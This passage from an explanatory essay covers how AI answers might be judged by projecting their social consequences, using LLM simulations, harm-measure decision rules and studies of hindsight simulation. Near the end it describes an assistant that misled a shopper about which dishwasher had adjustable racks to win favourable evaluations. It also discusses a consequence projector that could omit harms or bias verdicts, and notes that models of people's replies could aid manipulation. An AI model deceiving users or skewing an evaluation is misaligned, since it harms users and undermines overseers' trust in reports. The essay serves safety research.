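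This shows that the models could recognise the problem and usually didn't mention it. It's less clear that helpfulness was the reason. Unlike the practical prompt, the academic prompt also asked for an analysis of causal relationships, which may explain part of the difference. One scenario suggests that the type of request also matters. When a practical prompt asked how the company should judge the evidence, without mentioning causation, three of the four models were cautious in all ten trials. In the other five scenarios, the practical prompts assumed that the company would take some action, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious.

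The evidence is also narrow because all six scenarios concern AI in business. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses, although it was also one of the models tested. Okumura checked 50 of its scores by scoring the same responses blind, and agreed with 90% of them.

The school head's request is practical, like the practical prompts in the experiment, so an assistant would probably recommend a bonus scheme without mentioning how weak the evidence might be. Feedback from a projection could add that warning. But the projector may have the same fault, because its prompt takes for granted that the answer leads to further events, much as the practical prompts took an action for granted. If so, it would tend to attribute new teachers' resignations to the bonus and ignore their other reasons for leaving.

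Causal errors were the most common type when Sun and colleagues inspected their projections, so it could be worth asking the model to re-examine each causal link before the projected events are used as feedback. Okumura similarly suggests giving the proposal and the causal check to separate agents. Nobody appears to have tested such a check on models that project consequences. It might remove some unsupported links, but it wouldn't supply missing facts. For example, a model could list five other reasons why teachers resign without estimating how many would resign because of the bonus.

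### Chains of events over several years

None of these studies tests predictions of an open-ended chain of social events over several years. Such predictions are hard to score even after the years have passed. For example, "struggling pupils get less help" has no date or measure, so two observers at the same school could disagree about whether it happened. A researcher would need a version like "by July 2028, the lowest-scoring fifth of pupils will get fewer hours of extra teaching than they do now". The researcher would also have to record important events that the projector left out. Otherwise, a projector could get a good score by making only a few safe predictions.

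Testing long-term predictions also means testing old models. If a researcher records three-year projections in 2026, the outcomes won't be known until 2029, when developers will probably have replaced the model several times. Backtesting is faster but has the same limitation. To rule out leakage, the model must have been released before the events, so a three-year backtest in 2026 needs a model from 2023. The good results in forecasting tournaments are too recent to help, and according to Hindustan Times, competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test over several years.

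Nobody can observe the results of advice that wasn't followed, which leaves another gap. The head can introduce the simple bonus scheme or the revised one, but not both at the same school in the same year. If he introduces the revised scheme and few teachers leave, the revision may have prevented resignations, or the original scheme might have been harmless too.

With enough schools, a developer could randomly give each school one of the two answers and compare how many teachers leave in each group. This would measure the effect of giving the advice, whether or not heads follow it. Such a trial may be acceptable when both schemes are reasonable, but a developer should not hand out instructions for cheating on emissions tests, as in the Volkswagen case, to see whether the projected harm occurs. For the answers that seem most dangerous, researchers therefore have to rely on cases where someone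 has already made a similar decision.

Studies of past policies are the best source of such cases because they estimate what would have happened otherwise, but they may be in a model's training data. Researchers could avoid this by using studies published after the model's release, even if the policy is older. For example, the training data of a model released before 2026 might cover a bonus scheme from 2023, and perhaps teachers' first complaints, but it couldn't include an estimate of resignations that economists published in 2026. A large set of such studies would show how often a projector gets the direction of a social consequence right when the answer isn't in its training data.

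## Narrating events compared with simulating people

A projector can write that experienced teachers avoid the weakest classes, describing the staff as a group without representing any individual teacher. A developer could instead simulate each teacher, use a language model to decide what each one does, and count how many ask for an easier class. Sun and colleagues go a small way towards this by having their projector write feedback for each affected group, but the groups never react to one another.

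Social scientists call this method agent-based modelling, and each simulated person is an agent. It goes back to the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling modelled how segregated neighbourhoods can form. For decades the agents followed simple if-then rules, which many social scientists found too crude to represent people. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to play the agents, so the agents can now talk, remember and argue. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey of world models, classes such simulations as world models and gives a small town of 25 agents as an example.

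### One round of a simulation

Suppose a developer wants to try the bonus scheme on a simulated school with 40 teachers. Each teacher needs a profile, such as age, experience and personality. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, drew their profiles from 2,185 real survey records, so every combination of traits belonged to an actual person. Agents usually also have a memory of what has happened to them. The simulation then repeats six steps, which for the school might look like this:

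1. The program works out what each teacher can see, such as the bonus announcement, last year's marks and remarks from close colleagues.
2. A language model reads one teacher's profile, memory and observations and chooses an action, such as asking for a different class.
3. The program checks that the action is allowed, and asks again if it isn't.
4. Ordinary code carries out all the accepted actions, assigning classes and paying bonuses.
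5. The program records the actions and the new situation.
6. The next round starts from that situation.

After the last round, the program combines the individual results into one figure, for example the share of new teachers who have the weakest classes. The developer then runs the same school without the bonus. If $Y$ is that share and $E$ is the average over repeated runs, the simulated effect is

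$$\Delta = E[Y \mid \text{bonus}] - E[Y \mid \text{no bonus}]$$

A simulation therefore provides a comparison case, which Sun and colleagues' method lacks. But the comparison is only as accurate as the simulated teachers.

### What each method can represent

Simulated people can react to one another. If one teacher is excused from teaching a difficult class, her colleagues see this in the next round and may ask for the same, until the head has nobody left to assign. A projector, which narrates events, can write "others follow", but it doesn't keep count of teachers and classes.

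In the earlier example of the quiet street, a simulation with 3,000 drivers could show how many it takes to block the road, which a projection from a single answer can't. Simulations can also show differences between groups that nobody thought to ask about, if the profiles contain the relevant trait.

On the other hand, a simulated teacher can't go on strike unless somebody has programmed strikes, while a projector can introduce a strike, a court ruling or a newspaper story in one sentence. Larooij and Törnberg, in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), add that different mechanisms can produce the same large-scale pattern. A simulation in which new teachers leave therefore shows one possible reason for leaving, but real teachers may leave for another.

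### Coleman's boat

Sociologists have a scheme for how one condition of a society leads to another, named Coleman's boat after James Coleman. The path leads down from society to individuals and back up again. For the bonus scheme it has three parts:

- The scheme changes what each teacher knows, wants and expects (the situational mechanism).
- Each teacher decides what to do (the action-formation mechanism).
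- The decisions combine into a result for the school (the transformation mechanism).

A model that narrates events can go straight from the scheme to the result without simulating individuals. A simulation has to get every part right, and errors can build up along the way, which Zheng and colleagues call a "bias cascade". They prove with two small examples that realistic agents aren't enough to make a simulation accurate.

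In one example, a quarter of people believe that cooperating is worthwhile, and an intervention raises this to three quarters. The real people cooperate if and only if they believe it is worthwhile, so cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. The simulated people hold the same beliefs but always cooperate, perhaps because training has made the model agreeable, so the intervention has no effect on cooperation in the simulation.

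In the other example, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. In the second round, one player repeats her first choice, which the other player has seen. A human who copies her raises the rate of matching choices from 50% to 100%, while a simulated player who picks the opposite number lowers it to 0%. Both the human and the simulated player choose 1 half of the time, so a test of individual choices would show no difference between them.

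### Knowing a finding and reproducing it

Zheng and colleagues built REFLEX, a benchmark of 30 classic experiments on human groups. Each experiment has conditions that differ in one factor, such as whether members can punish those who contribute nothing. The researchers asked eight models directly which way the factor would change the result. They also had each model play the participants, usually 8 to 12 of them, with five different sets of profiles. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model was wrong as often as it was right.

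| Model | Asked directly | Playing the participants |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.847 | 0.453 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.800 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.753 | 0.287 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.713 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.707 | 0.260 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.680 | 0.307 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.647 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.533 | 0.140 |

Every model did significantly worse in the simulation. The best one, GLM-5.3, got the direction right in 66% of its simulations and wrong in 21%. The rest showed no effect.

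The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. The factor increased the result in 27 of the 30 experiments, so a program that always answered "increase" would score 0.8, if the questions named the conditions in the same order as the paper's list. The experiments are also famous, and the models have probably read about them. The gap may be a poor measure of how well models understand society, but the low scores in the second column are a problem in any case.

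Two examples show how the simulations failed. In one experiment, readers see a comment that starts with either no votes or one upvote, and the early upvote should attract more. In one simulation, all 12 readers upvoted the comment whatever its starting score, so the early vote could make no difference. Another experiment compares how a new behaviour spreads through tightly clustered groups and through random contacts. Clustering should help because people hear about the behaviour from several friends. In one run, however, the four agents who linked the cluster to everyone else declined to adopt the behaviour, and news of it reached only 8 of the 14 other agents, compared with all 14 in the random network.

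Results also got worse when there were more steps between the intervention and its outcome. The averages below cover all eight models and use the published scores for each experiment.

| What happens between intervention and outcome | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it directly changes what agents see or earn | 4 | 0.54 |
| One reaction by another agent or the environment | 9 | 0.34 |
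| Effects build up over several rounds | 9 | 0.29 |
| Agents anticipate one another or build on shared knowledge | 8 | 0.08 |

This pattern fits a bias cascade, but it doesn't prove one. Zheng and colleagues assigned the experiments to these levels by hand and couldn't observe where an error began. One experiment on the last level came out right in every run.

Telling GLM-5.3's agents what the model had predicted raised its score only to 0.52, which could be due to chance. Doubling the number of agents had the same result. Rewording the general instruction to play a role had a much larger effect. Scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 across instructions that meant roughly the same thing. A developer who simulated the bonus scheme with a single wording could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the bonus.

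The experiments could be reproduced. Zheng and colleagues had GLM-5.3 write fixed rules for the agents in a single attempt, and agents following them scored 0.853. The model had information about how the simulated environment worked, so it may have tailored the rules to the expected results. Even so, language models seem better at describing human behavior than imitating it.

### A simulation for emergency planners

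Planners may find a simulation useful even if they don't trust its results. For *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) worked with an American university's emergency team, which has to plan for evacuating a graduation ceremony in a stadium. Their program, also called WhatIf, simulates 12,278 people with profiles and family groups. A language model decides where each person wants to go and why, and a conventional program moves the crowd. While the simulation runs, the planners can add police, close exits, reword announcements or ask any simulated person to explain their behavior. They can also go back and try something else.

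Five members of the team tested it, three of whom had given interviews during its design. Each spent 30 minutes on a guided tornado exercise and 45 minutes planning alone for a gunman in the stadium. Three of them then worked on the second scenario together for 40 minutes. In the individual sessions, they created 14 simulations and made 259 changes.

One planner saw that people who needed a ramp had to cross the whole stadium during the shooting because only one accessible exit was available. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier discussion exercises. Another planner was frustrated when agents ignored his announcement and went towards an exit near a fire. He then realised he had assumed people would do as they were told.

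The planners also found faults. Under gunfire, the agents gathered in orderly groups. One planner interviewed them and learned that they were trying to reach agreement before moving. Another planner found the agents' answers too similar. The model left out tunnels that the team considers in its real plans.

The study had no comparison group that planned without the program, so it can't show how much the simulation helped. The map itself lacked the ramps, so a much simpler simulation might have revealed their absence too. Li and colleagues recommend WhatIf for exploring plans and questioning assumptions, and don't claim that it can forecast events. Projections are best used in much the same way when revising an answer.

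### The dispute over validation

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such simulations. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language models played people who influenced one another. Many of the studies checked only whether the simulated behaviour looked believable, and even the most rigorous tests did not establish that the results were accurate enough for their purpose. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that the main problems can be solved. The two papers appeared in the same month, and neither is a direct response to the other.

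| Objection by Larooij and Törnberg | Reply available from Anthis and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Many studies test only whether behaviour looks believable. | Some studies compare simulations with real data. In one covering 70 experiments, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in effects, after correction for measurement error. |
| Agents act out stereotypes of social groups. | Richer profiles help. With interview transcripts from 1,052 people, a model predicted their survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. |
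| Nobody can trace why a model chose an action. | Models may indeed reach humanlike results by unhumanlike means. Researchers should test more than the final result and use tools for looking inside models as these improve. |
| Agents may replay events from the training data. | Most tests do use familiar questions and populations. Simulations need to prove themselves on unfamiliar ones. |

The replies about accuracy are good evidence for simulating people who answer questions on their own. They are much weaker evidence for simulating people who react to one another, the only kind of simulation that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed. REFLEX tests this harder case, and its results support the sceptics.

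Anthis and colleagues recommend simulating people with language models only for pilot studies and exploration for now. They also report that models' choices can vary much less than people's, which matters when simulating crowding. In one game, each player asks for 11 to 20 points and gets 20 extra for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's requests varied widely around a median of 17. If simulated drivers are this alike, they will all take the same side street, and the simulation will exaggerate the jam.

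Both sides could accept the condition in the title of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). For the bonus scheme, this would mean at least repeating the simulation with different wordings, profiles and models.

### Learning how beliefs shift

A third method neither narrates events nor simulates individuals. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, train a model to predict how a group's beliefs change after a piece of news. They measure belief by prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on questions such as whether a central bank will raise its rate. From the recent prices $s_t$ and a news event $e$, the model predicts a change $\mu$, which gives the next day's price:

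$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = s_t + \mu(s_t, e)$$

The data don't record which news moved a price. A larger language model therefore looks at each change after the fact and judges which report, if any, best explains it. A smaller model learns from these judgements. A user can try out an imagined event by putting it in place of $e$.

For price changes that the larger model had linked to news, the trained model predicted the direction correctly in 84.5% of cases on Kalshi, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.5, a much larger model. On Polymarket the figures were 68.5% and 53.4%. These cases were only 19% of the Kalshi data and 10% of the Polymarket data, and they were selected with hindsight. Across all cases, the trained model's average error was no smaller than GPT-5.5's.

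Yu and colleagues warn that the method's results are unreliable for imagined events unlike those in the training data, and that it can attribute a price change to the wrong news. In one case it linked a drop in a bet on the cryptocurrency Ethereum to an article saying Ethereum's price was flat. The bigger obstacle to judging AI answers this way is that most social consequences have no market price, and traders' expectations are not the same as harm to pupils.

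### Which method for which question

| Question about the answer | Method | Cost in language-model calls |
|---|---|---|
| What might the user have overlooked? | Narrated events | 24 for the school, including the revision |
| What if many people follow the advice and affect one another? | Simulated people | 4,000 for 40 teachers over ten rounds, with and without the bonus, five times each |
| How would a public announcement change expectations that a market tracks? | Learned belief shifts | One per imagined event, after training on thousands of price changes |

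Somebody also has to write and check the simulation's code for the school's rules. Simulating all 12,000 of Sun and colleagues' training prompts would take 48 million calls instead of 288,000, and each prompt would need its own small simulated world.

WhatIf saves money by using a small model and calling it only when an agent's circumstances change, so most rounds take a second or two. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that less reasoning per agent can make behaviour less realistic, especially under extreme stress.

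For most answers, a developer would do better to start with narrated events and simulate only the steps where people's actions interfere with one another. For the school, that would be when teachers ask for classes. The developer could also have a language model write rules for how the teachers act instead of playing them, as in the REFLEX test. The rules take very little computing power to run, and a head teacher could read them and point out which ones are wrong.

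## From projected events to a safety verdict

A projection describes what may happen after an answer, but not whether an assistant should give that answer. For a verdict, an evaluator also needs a harm measure, which assigns a number to each projected chain of events, and a rule for comparing answers when nobody knows which chain will occur. Sun and colleagues say they aim to minimise the risk to each affected group, but they give no rule for cases where protecting one group hurts another. They pass the projected events to a language model that rewrites the answer, so any weighing of one harm against another is hidden in the rewriting step.

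Suppose the assistant has two possible answers for the school head, and the evaluator measures harm by the number of pupils who fall behind. Under answer A, one pupil usually falls behind, but there is a small probability $p$ that a new teacher resigns mid-year and 30 fall behind instead. Under answer B, two pupils fall behind for certain.

### Five rules

To calculate the expected harm of an answer, the evaluator multiplies the harm of each chain by its probability and adds up the results:

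$$E[H \mid a] = \sum_c P(c \mid a)\, h(c)$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $c$ runs over the chains, and $h(c)$ is the harm of a chain measured against the comparison case. Exactly one chain must come true, so that the probabilities add up to one. The branches in Sun and colleagues' tree don't meet this condition, because teachers can practise old test papers and avoid the weakest classes in the same year. Adding up whole branches would also count shared events more than once.

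Answer A has an expected harm of $(1-p) \times 1 + p \times 30 = 1 + 29p$, and answer B has an expected harm of 2. A is therefore better when $p$ is below 1/29, or about 3.4%.

Four other rules need less information:

- Judging by the most likely chain always favours A, since the resignation is unlikely.
- Judging by the worst chain always favours B, even if the chance of a resignation is one in a million.
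- A probability threshold rejects any answer whose chance of serious harm exceeds a limit. If "serious" means ten or more pupils and the limit is 2%, the rule rejects A once $p$ passes 2%. Below that, both answers pass.
- Dominance removes an answer if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. With usual harm and worst harm as the measures, A wins on one and B on the other, so both stay. An answer that left three pupils behind for certain would go, because B beats it on both.

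| Rule | If $p$ is 1% | If $p$ is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | A (1.29 against 2) | B (2 against 2.45) |
| Most likely chain | A | A |
| Worst chain | B | B |
| Threshold of 2% | Both pass | B |
| Dominance | Both stay | Both stay |

A projector could reasonably label both a 1% and a 5% probability as "low". The expected-harm rule gives opposite verdicts for the two, so an evaluator with only the label can't apply it.

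### Labels in place of numbers

Safety engineers know this problem from risk matrices, tables that turn a frequency label and a severity label into a priority such as medium or high. Many organisations use them, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found little research that rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. On an American military scale, both leaks arguably count as frequent, but only the one-ounce spill counts as negligible. The first leak therefore gets a medium rating and the second a high one, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. A projector's labels could similarly rank one dramatic resignation above a small loss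 that every pupil suffers every week.

A matrix also needs a common scale for different kinds of loss. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a single matrix can cover injuries, environmental damage and lost reputation if someone can express them all in common terms, such as money.

AI developers use similar scales. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares models trained to refuse dangerous requests with models trained to help as much as they safely can. A reasoning model grades each unsafe answer on four levels that combine severity and likelihood. An answer counts as "high" if its worst case is severe or if it is likely to do at least moderate harm. It counts as "negligible" if its worst case is mild or if harm is extremely unlikely. An answer with a tiny chance of causing a disaster fits both definitions, so its grade depends on whether the grader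 gives priority to the worst case or to its low probability.

### A model that predicts several replies

Pham and colleagues replace labels with numbers in a much smaller setting, a conversation. Their Distributional Social World Model helps an agent decide what to say next. For each action the agent considers, the model predicts several groups of similar replies from the other side. Each group has an example reply, a probability, and predicted values for outcomes such as revenue or leaked secrets, both immediately after the reply and at the end of the conversation. A remainder group covers all other replies.

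The training data came from the repeated simulations described earlier. Each group's share of 50 runs became its probability, and its average outcomes became its values. A model with four billion parameters first learned to reproduce these summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for matching the probabilities, covering the replies that had occurred and predicting the outcomes accurately.

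When the agent has to act, it proposes up to four actions, and the model predicts the replies to each. Ordinary code then applies several of the rules above. It first removes actions that would break a constraint clearly more often than the best alternative, and then removes dominated actions. The agent sees the expected outcomes and the two most likely replies for each remaining action, and chooses one.

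The earlier seller example shows why the choice of rule matters. The buyer will probably accept either price, so a seller who considers only the most likely reply would ask for $90. A seller who maximises expected revenue would ask for $80, because the buyer is much more likely to accept it. The worst-case rule doesn't favour either price, since the buyer may walk away from both.

Pham and colleagues tested the model in five simulated environments, two of which were not used in its training. It had the best average on 13 of 15 metrics. The two exceptions were how accurately agents answered questions about what they had learned and how often they committed serious privacy violations. The final model's violation rate was 24.5%, compared with 22.8% for a version without reinforcement learning and 34.9% for an agent acting without predictions.

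They also changed the predictions to see which parts mattered. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Predictions used | Customer's gain in a negotiation | Goals reached in role-play (0–10) | Goals reached in scripted scenes (0–1) | Rise in consensus in mediation | Handling of private information (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replies with predicted probabilities | 272.8 | 8.21 | 0.72 | 0.063 | 0.251 |
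| All replies, equally weighted | 254.6 | 8.16 | 0.68 | 0.055 | 0.230 |
| Most likely reply only | 243.9 | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.053 | 0.219 |

When they distorted the probabilities instead, performance fell to between 77 and 90% of its original level at the strongest distortion they report. In all five environments, using only the most likely reply worked worse than weighting all replies equally. This gives some support to the approach of Sun and colleagues, whose tree has many branches and no numerical weights. But the model's groups consisted mostly of common replies, so equal weights could not distort much. In a tree of social events, equal weights would make a freak accident count as much as an everyday reaction.

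Nobody has tried the method with people, only with language models. The predictions also end when the conversation does, while harm to a school's pupils may only begin after the head closes the chat window. Pham and colleagues did not test calibration, so their results show that the probabilities were useful but not that they were accurate. Fifty runs give probabilities in steps of 2%, which is too coarse to tell reliably whether $p$ is above or below 3.4%. That many runs can also miss rare replies. In four of the five environments, language models also judged at least some of the outcomes, and their scores agreed only partly with one researcher's, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.76.

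The paper states that the filters "are not safety mechanisms", because they use predicted averages. An action with a small chance of disaster can pass if its average outcome is good. The paper also warns that a model of how people will respond could help an agent pressure or manipulate them.

### The case for expected harm

Expected utility theory holds that people should choose the option with the highest average value, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally, although it faces serious challenges. One traditional argument for it is that people who follow it do better in the long run. Another is a proof that people who depart from it either contradict their own plans over time or stop judging acts purely by their consequences.

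The long-run argument suits a developer whose assistant answers millions of people. If 1,000 schools receive answer A and $p$ is 1%, about 1,290 pupils will fall behind, compared with 2,000 if they receive answer B. A developer who always avoids the worst chain would choose B, leaving about 710 more pupils behind to prevent roughly ten bad cases.

The worst-case rule also depends on which events the projector generates. Adding events to a tree can't remove the worst outcome already found and may reveal a worse one, so a deeper search never makes an answer look safer. Refusals have a worst case too, since the woman who asks how to manage without her antidepressant may come to serious harm if the assistant turns her away.

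Very unlikely catastrophes can still dominate a verdict based on expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of harming a billion people has an expected harm of 1,000 people, more than almost any everyday advice could cause, and a model projecting consequences can invent a chain of events like this for nearly any answer. Some philosophers therefore recommend treating very small probabilities as zero. For these projections, it would be better to check first what evidence supports the one-in-a-million estimate.

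### The case for precaution

The calculation for 1,000 schools assumes that their risks are independent. If a national shortage of teachers caused the resignations, they might happen everywhere at once. The expected harm would still be 1,290 pupils, but there would now be a 99% chance of harming 1,000 and a 1% chance of harming 30,000. A developer has reason to give the second possibility more weight than it gets in the average, especially if the damage is permanent and no later success can make up for it.

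Often the probability itself is unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who can bet on three tennis matches. In the first, she knows the players are evenly matched. In the second, she knows nothing about either player, and in the third, she knows one is much better but not which one. She would give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, but it seems reasonable to bet only on the first. Similarly, a projector's 50% deserves more weight if it comes from studies of hundreds of schools than if it is a guess.

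A cautious evaluator can work with a range. If $p$ is between 1% and 5%, the expected harm of answer A is between 1.29 and 2.45. One rule is to use the least favourable end of the range. The evaluator then chooses B, because its expected harm is 2 and A's is 2.45. The encyclopedia calls this rule apparently too pessimistic and describes a compromise, which is to take a weighted average of the two ends. With that compromise, the evaluator chooses A if the favourable end gets more than about 39% of the weight.

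Such caution helps only if the range includes the truth. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails that reject an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. One guardrail used the highest estimate from a set of candidate theories. It tended to overestimate the probability of harm, but with some settings it usually underestimated that probability for truly dangerous actions.

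The same experiments show a weakness of thresholds. A guardrail that used the true probabilities almost eliminated the simulated agent's deaths when the limit was low enough, but the agent often died when the limit was 10%. Repetition probably explains this, since an agent that takes ten actions with a 10% risk each has a 65% chance of dying. A developer who sets a limit for each answer should therefore consider how many people will receive similar answers.

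Another option is to focus on the bad cases, not just the very worst. *SHARP* (2026) argues that worst-case failures drive social harm more than average behaviour does, and it compares models with statistics that emphasise high-harm answers. Three language models score each answer without projecting what follows. An evaluator could apply the same idea to projected chains by averaging the harm in the worst 5% of cases. For answer A, this average exceeds 2 once $p$ passes 0.17%, which is one-twentieth of the probability at which the switch occurs with expected harm.

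The choice of harm measure can also make the verdict more cautious. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) compares an option worth 0.5 for certain with a gamble that is worth 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. If harm is measured against a default of 1, the certain option does a harm of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected harm of $p$, so the gamble is better when $p$ is below 50%. If the default is 0.5, the certain option does no harm and is better however small $p$ is. At the school, an evaluator who considers two pupils falling behind acceptable would count only the harm beyond that. Answer B would then score zero and answer A would score $28p$, so even the expected-harm rule would always choose B.

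Expected harm is the better starting point for ordinary advice, because a rule against every conceivable disaster would block most of the useful answers. A strict limit makes more sense for severe and irreversible harms whose probability nobody can estimate well. A developer can use both by first removing answers that break the limit and then comparing the rest by expected harm.

### Value choices inside the harm measure

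To apply any rule except dominance, someone must decide how different harms compare, and even dominance requires a list of whose harm to measure. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood of harm for the particular user on a seven-point scale and rates severity separately. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt gets the highest likelihood score. The scale would improve a projection of what happens to the user, but it would have missed the harm in the grants case, where Fox was the user and other people lost their funding.

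A verdict that covers several groups requires weighing their harms against each other. To compare categories of harm from AI incidents, *AI Harmonics* (2025) first ranks the affected groups by how serious harm to each one is. It uses only the order, so scoring harm to the general public as 9 or 10 gives the same result if the ranking doesn't change. This avoids false precision, but the order is itself a moral judgement, and it can't determine how many pupils' lost lessons would outweigh one teacher's lost job.

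The philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to choose such weights. Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility* that Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would occupy in it. He thought they would focus on the worst place they might get, and from this he derived a special concern for the worst-off. An evaluator who followed him would judge the bonus scheme mainly by its effect on pupils in the weakest classes, even if average marks rose.

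Averaging too early can hide what happens to these pupils. Pham and colleagues give an example with two measures, which could stand for the interests of two groups. One action is equally likely to produce scores of 1.0 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 1.0. Another is equally likely to produce 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.8. Each group's average is 0.6 under both actions, so they look equally good. If the evaluator scores each outcome with a formula that penalises imbalance before averaging, the second action scores higher, 0.75 to 0.67.

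Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, put most of these choices into a formula that anyone can inspect. Their system judges a prompt by what could follow if a model complied with it. A language model lists the affected groups and the possible effects on each, and labels every effect by likelihood, extent and whether it comes immediately or later. The harmfulness score adds up a product of weights over all effects $e$:

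$$S = \sum_e w_{action} \times w_{likelihood} \times w_{extent} \times w_{time}$$

The score counts benefits as negative and gives them a reduced weight. The researchers fitted 28 weights to 500 prompts, half of them labelled harmful. On public benchmarks the system averaged 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful prompts a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The existing moderation systems in the comparison averaged below 0.72.

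The fitted weights would be a poor choice for scoring indirect harm. Immediate, highly likely effects dominated the score, while unlikely effects counted for almost nothing. A benefit counted only 7.59% as much as a comparable harm. These values are useful for predicting the labels of prompts that are mostly plainly harmful or plainly harmless, but they don't show how much an unlikely or delayed harm should count. The sum also treats each listed group as one unit whatever its size, so listing "teachers" and "new teachers" separately could count the same people twice.

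Discounting later harms because they are less certain would count the uncertainty twice, since their lower probabilities already account for it. A better reason to discount them is that people may have time to prevent them, though a projector could include those efforts as events. Delay alone is harder to justify as a reason, because a pupil's suffering is no less severe if it happens in ten years.

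The table shows how such choices would change the point at which expected harm switches from answer A to answer B.

| Value choice | A is better until $p$ reaches |
|---|---|
| Every pupil counts equally and benefits are ignored | 3.4% |
| The 30 pupils count double because they were already struggling | 1.7% |
| Their harm comes ten years later and loses 3% of its weight per year | 4.7% |
| A also helps ten other pupils, and benefits count as much as harms | 38% |
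| A also helps ten other pupils, and benefits count at 7.59% | 6.1% |

People can reasonably disagree about these weights, so an evaluator could calculate the verdict under several sets of them. One rule described in the Stanford Encyclopedia permits any option that comes out best under at least one set. If the chance of a resignation is 1%, answer A wins in every row of the table, so the disagreement doesn't change the verdict. At 4%, it wins in three rows and loses in two. In that case, the head of the school may be better placed to choose than the developer, because the head knows the pupils.

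## Whether the simulator itself must be safe

Every verdict depends on the events the projector writes. Sun and colleagues nevertheless claim that the projector doesn't need to be able to judge whether an answer is safe, or to be aligned (trained to act in keeping with human values). They argue that it "purely serves as a state inference mechanism rather than making decisions". If they are right, a developer can use any model that knows enough about society, including the assistant that wrote the answer.

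The idea is reasonable up to a point. Someone who doesn't care about struggling pupils can still predict that they will get less help. A model without safety training may even be better at predicting ugly events, since a safety-trained model might refuse to describe them. But Sun and colleagues did not test the idea. The projector in their benchmark tests was always GPT-4o-mini, which is safety-trained.

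The claim assumes that the simulator has no stake in the verdict, that it chooses events neutrally, and that its errors do not depend on the answer.

### Stakes and omissions

An off-the-shelf projector is not rewarded when an answer passes, but a developer can change this by training it on the verdicts its projections lead to. It could also happen by accident if one model writes both the answers and the projections, since training it to give answers that pass might also make its projections more optimistic. Sun and colleagues avoided this by leaving GPT-4o-mini unchanged while they trained Vicuna.

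The projector's neutrality is harder to defend. In the school example, it lists 39 of the many events that could follow from the bonus scheme. It could fill the list with rising marks, grateful parents and praise in the local newspaper, and never mention the weakest classes. Each event might be likely, but the feedback would give the assistant no reason to change its answer. The projector also rates how severe each event is and describes what each group would worry about, which requires it to model what people care about, even if it doesn't share their values.

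Liang and colleagues, who developed hindsight simulation, describe a shopper who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. An assistant trained with hindsight simulation told her that only the $950 model had them. She bought it, although a $770 model had them too. During training, evaluators had seen only part of each outcome. An evaluator who learns that the dishwasher has adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper one does too, has no reason to mark the assistant down.

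### Foresight and hindsight

The best support for using an imperfect simulator comes from Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). They start with the user's utility, which is how well things go for her after the conversation ends at time $k$:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r$ is the benefit at each step, which depends on the state of the world $s_t$ and her action $a_t$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later benefits less weight, and $N$ is the number of steps considered.

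Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, including anything the assistant has led her to believe. Let $\bar{U}(s, z)$ be her average utility if the world is really in state $s$ and she acts on $z$. The foresight value is what she expects at that moment, and the hindsight value is what the simulator expects:

$$V_{foresight} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[\bar{U}(s, z)\big] \qquad V_{hindsight} = E_{s \sim P_W}\big[\bar{U}(s, z)\big]$$

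The foresight and hindsight values differ only in whose beliefs about the world they average over. The foresight value uses the user's beliefs $b$, which depend on $z$, so the assistant can raise it just by making her more hopeful. The hindsight value uses the simulator's beliefs $P_W$, which must not depend on the conversation, so that the assistant can raise it only by changing what she does.

Suppose a shop has only one television, with 4K resolution, and the shopper needs 8K. If the assistant tells the truth, she buys nothing and her utility is 0. If it claims that the television has 8K, she buys it, and her utility is 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. Someone who gives the claim a probability $q$ therefore expects her utility to be $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$.

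| Who predicts the outcome | Probability of 8K after the false claim | Value of the false claim | Value of the truth |
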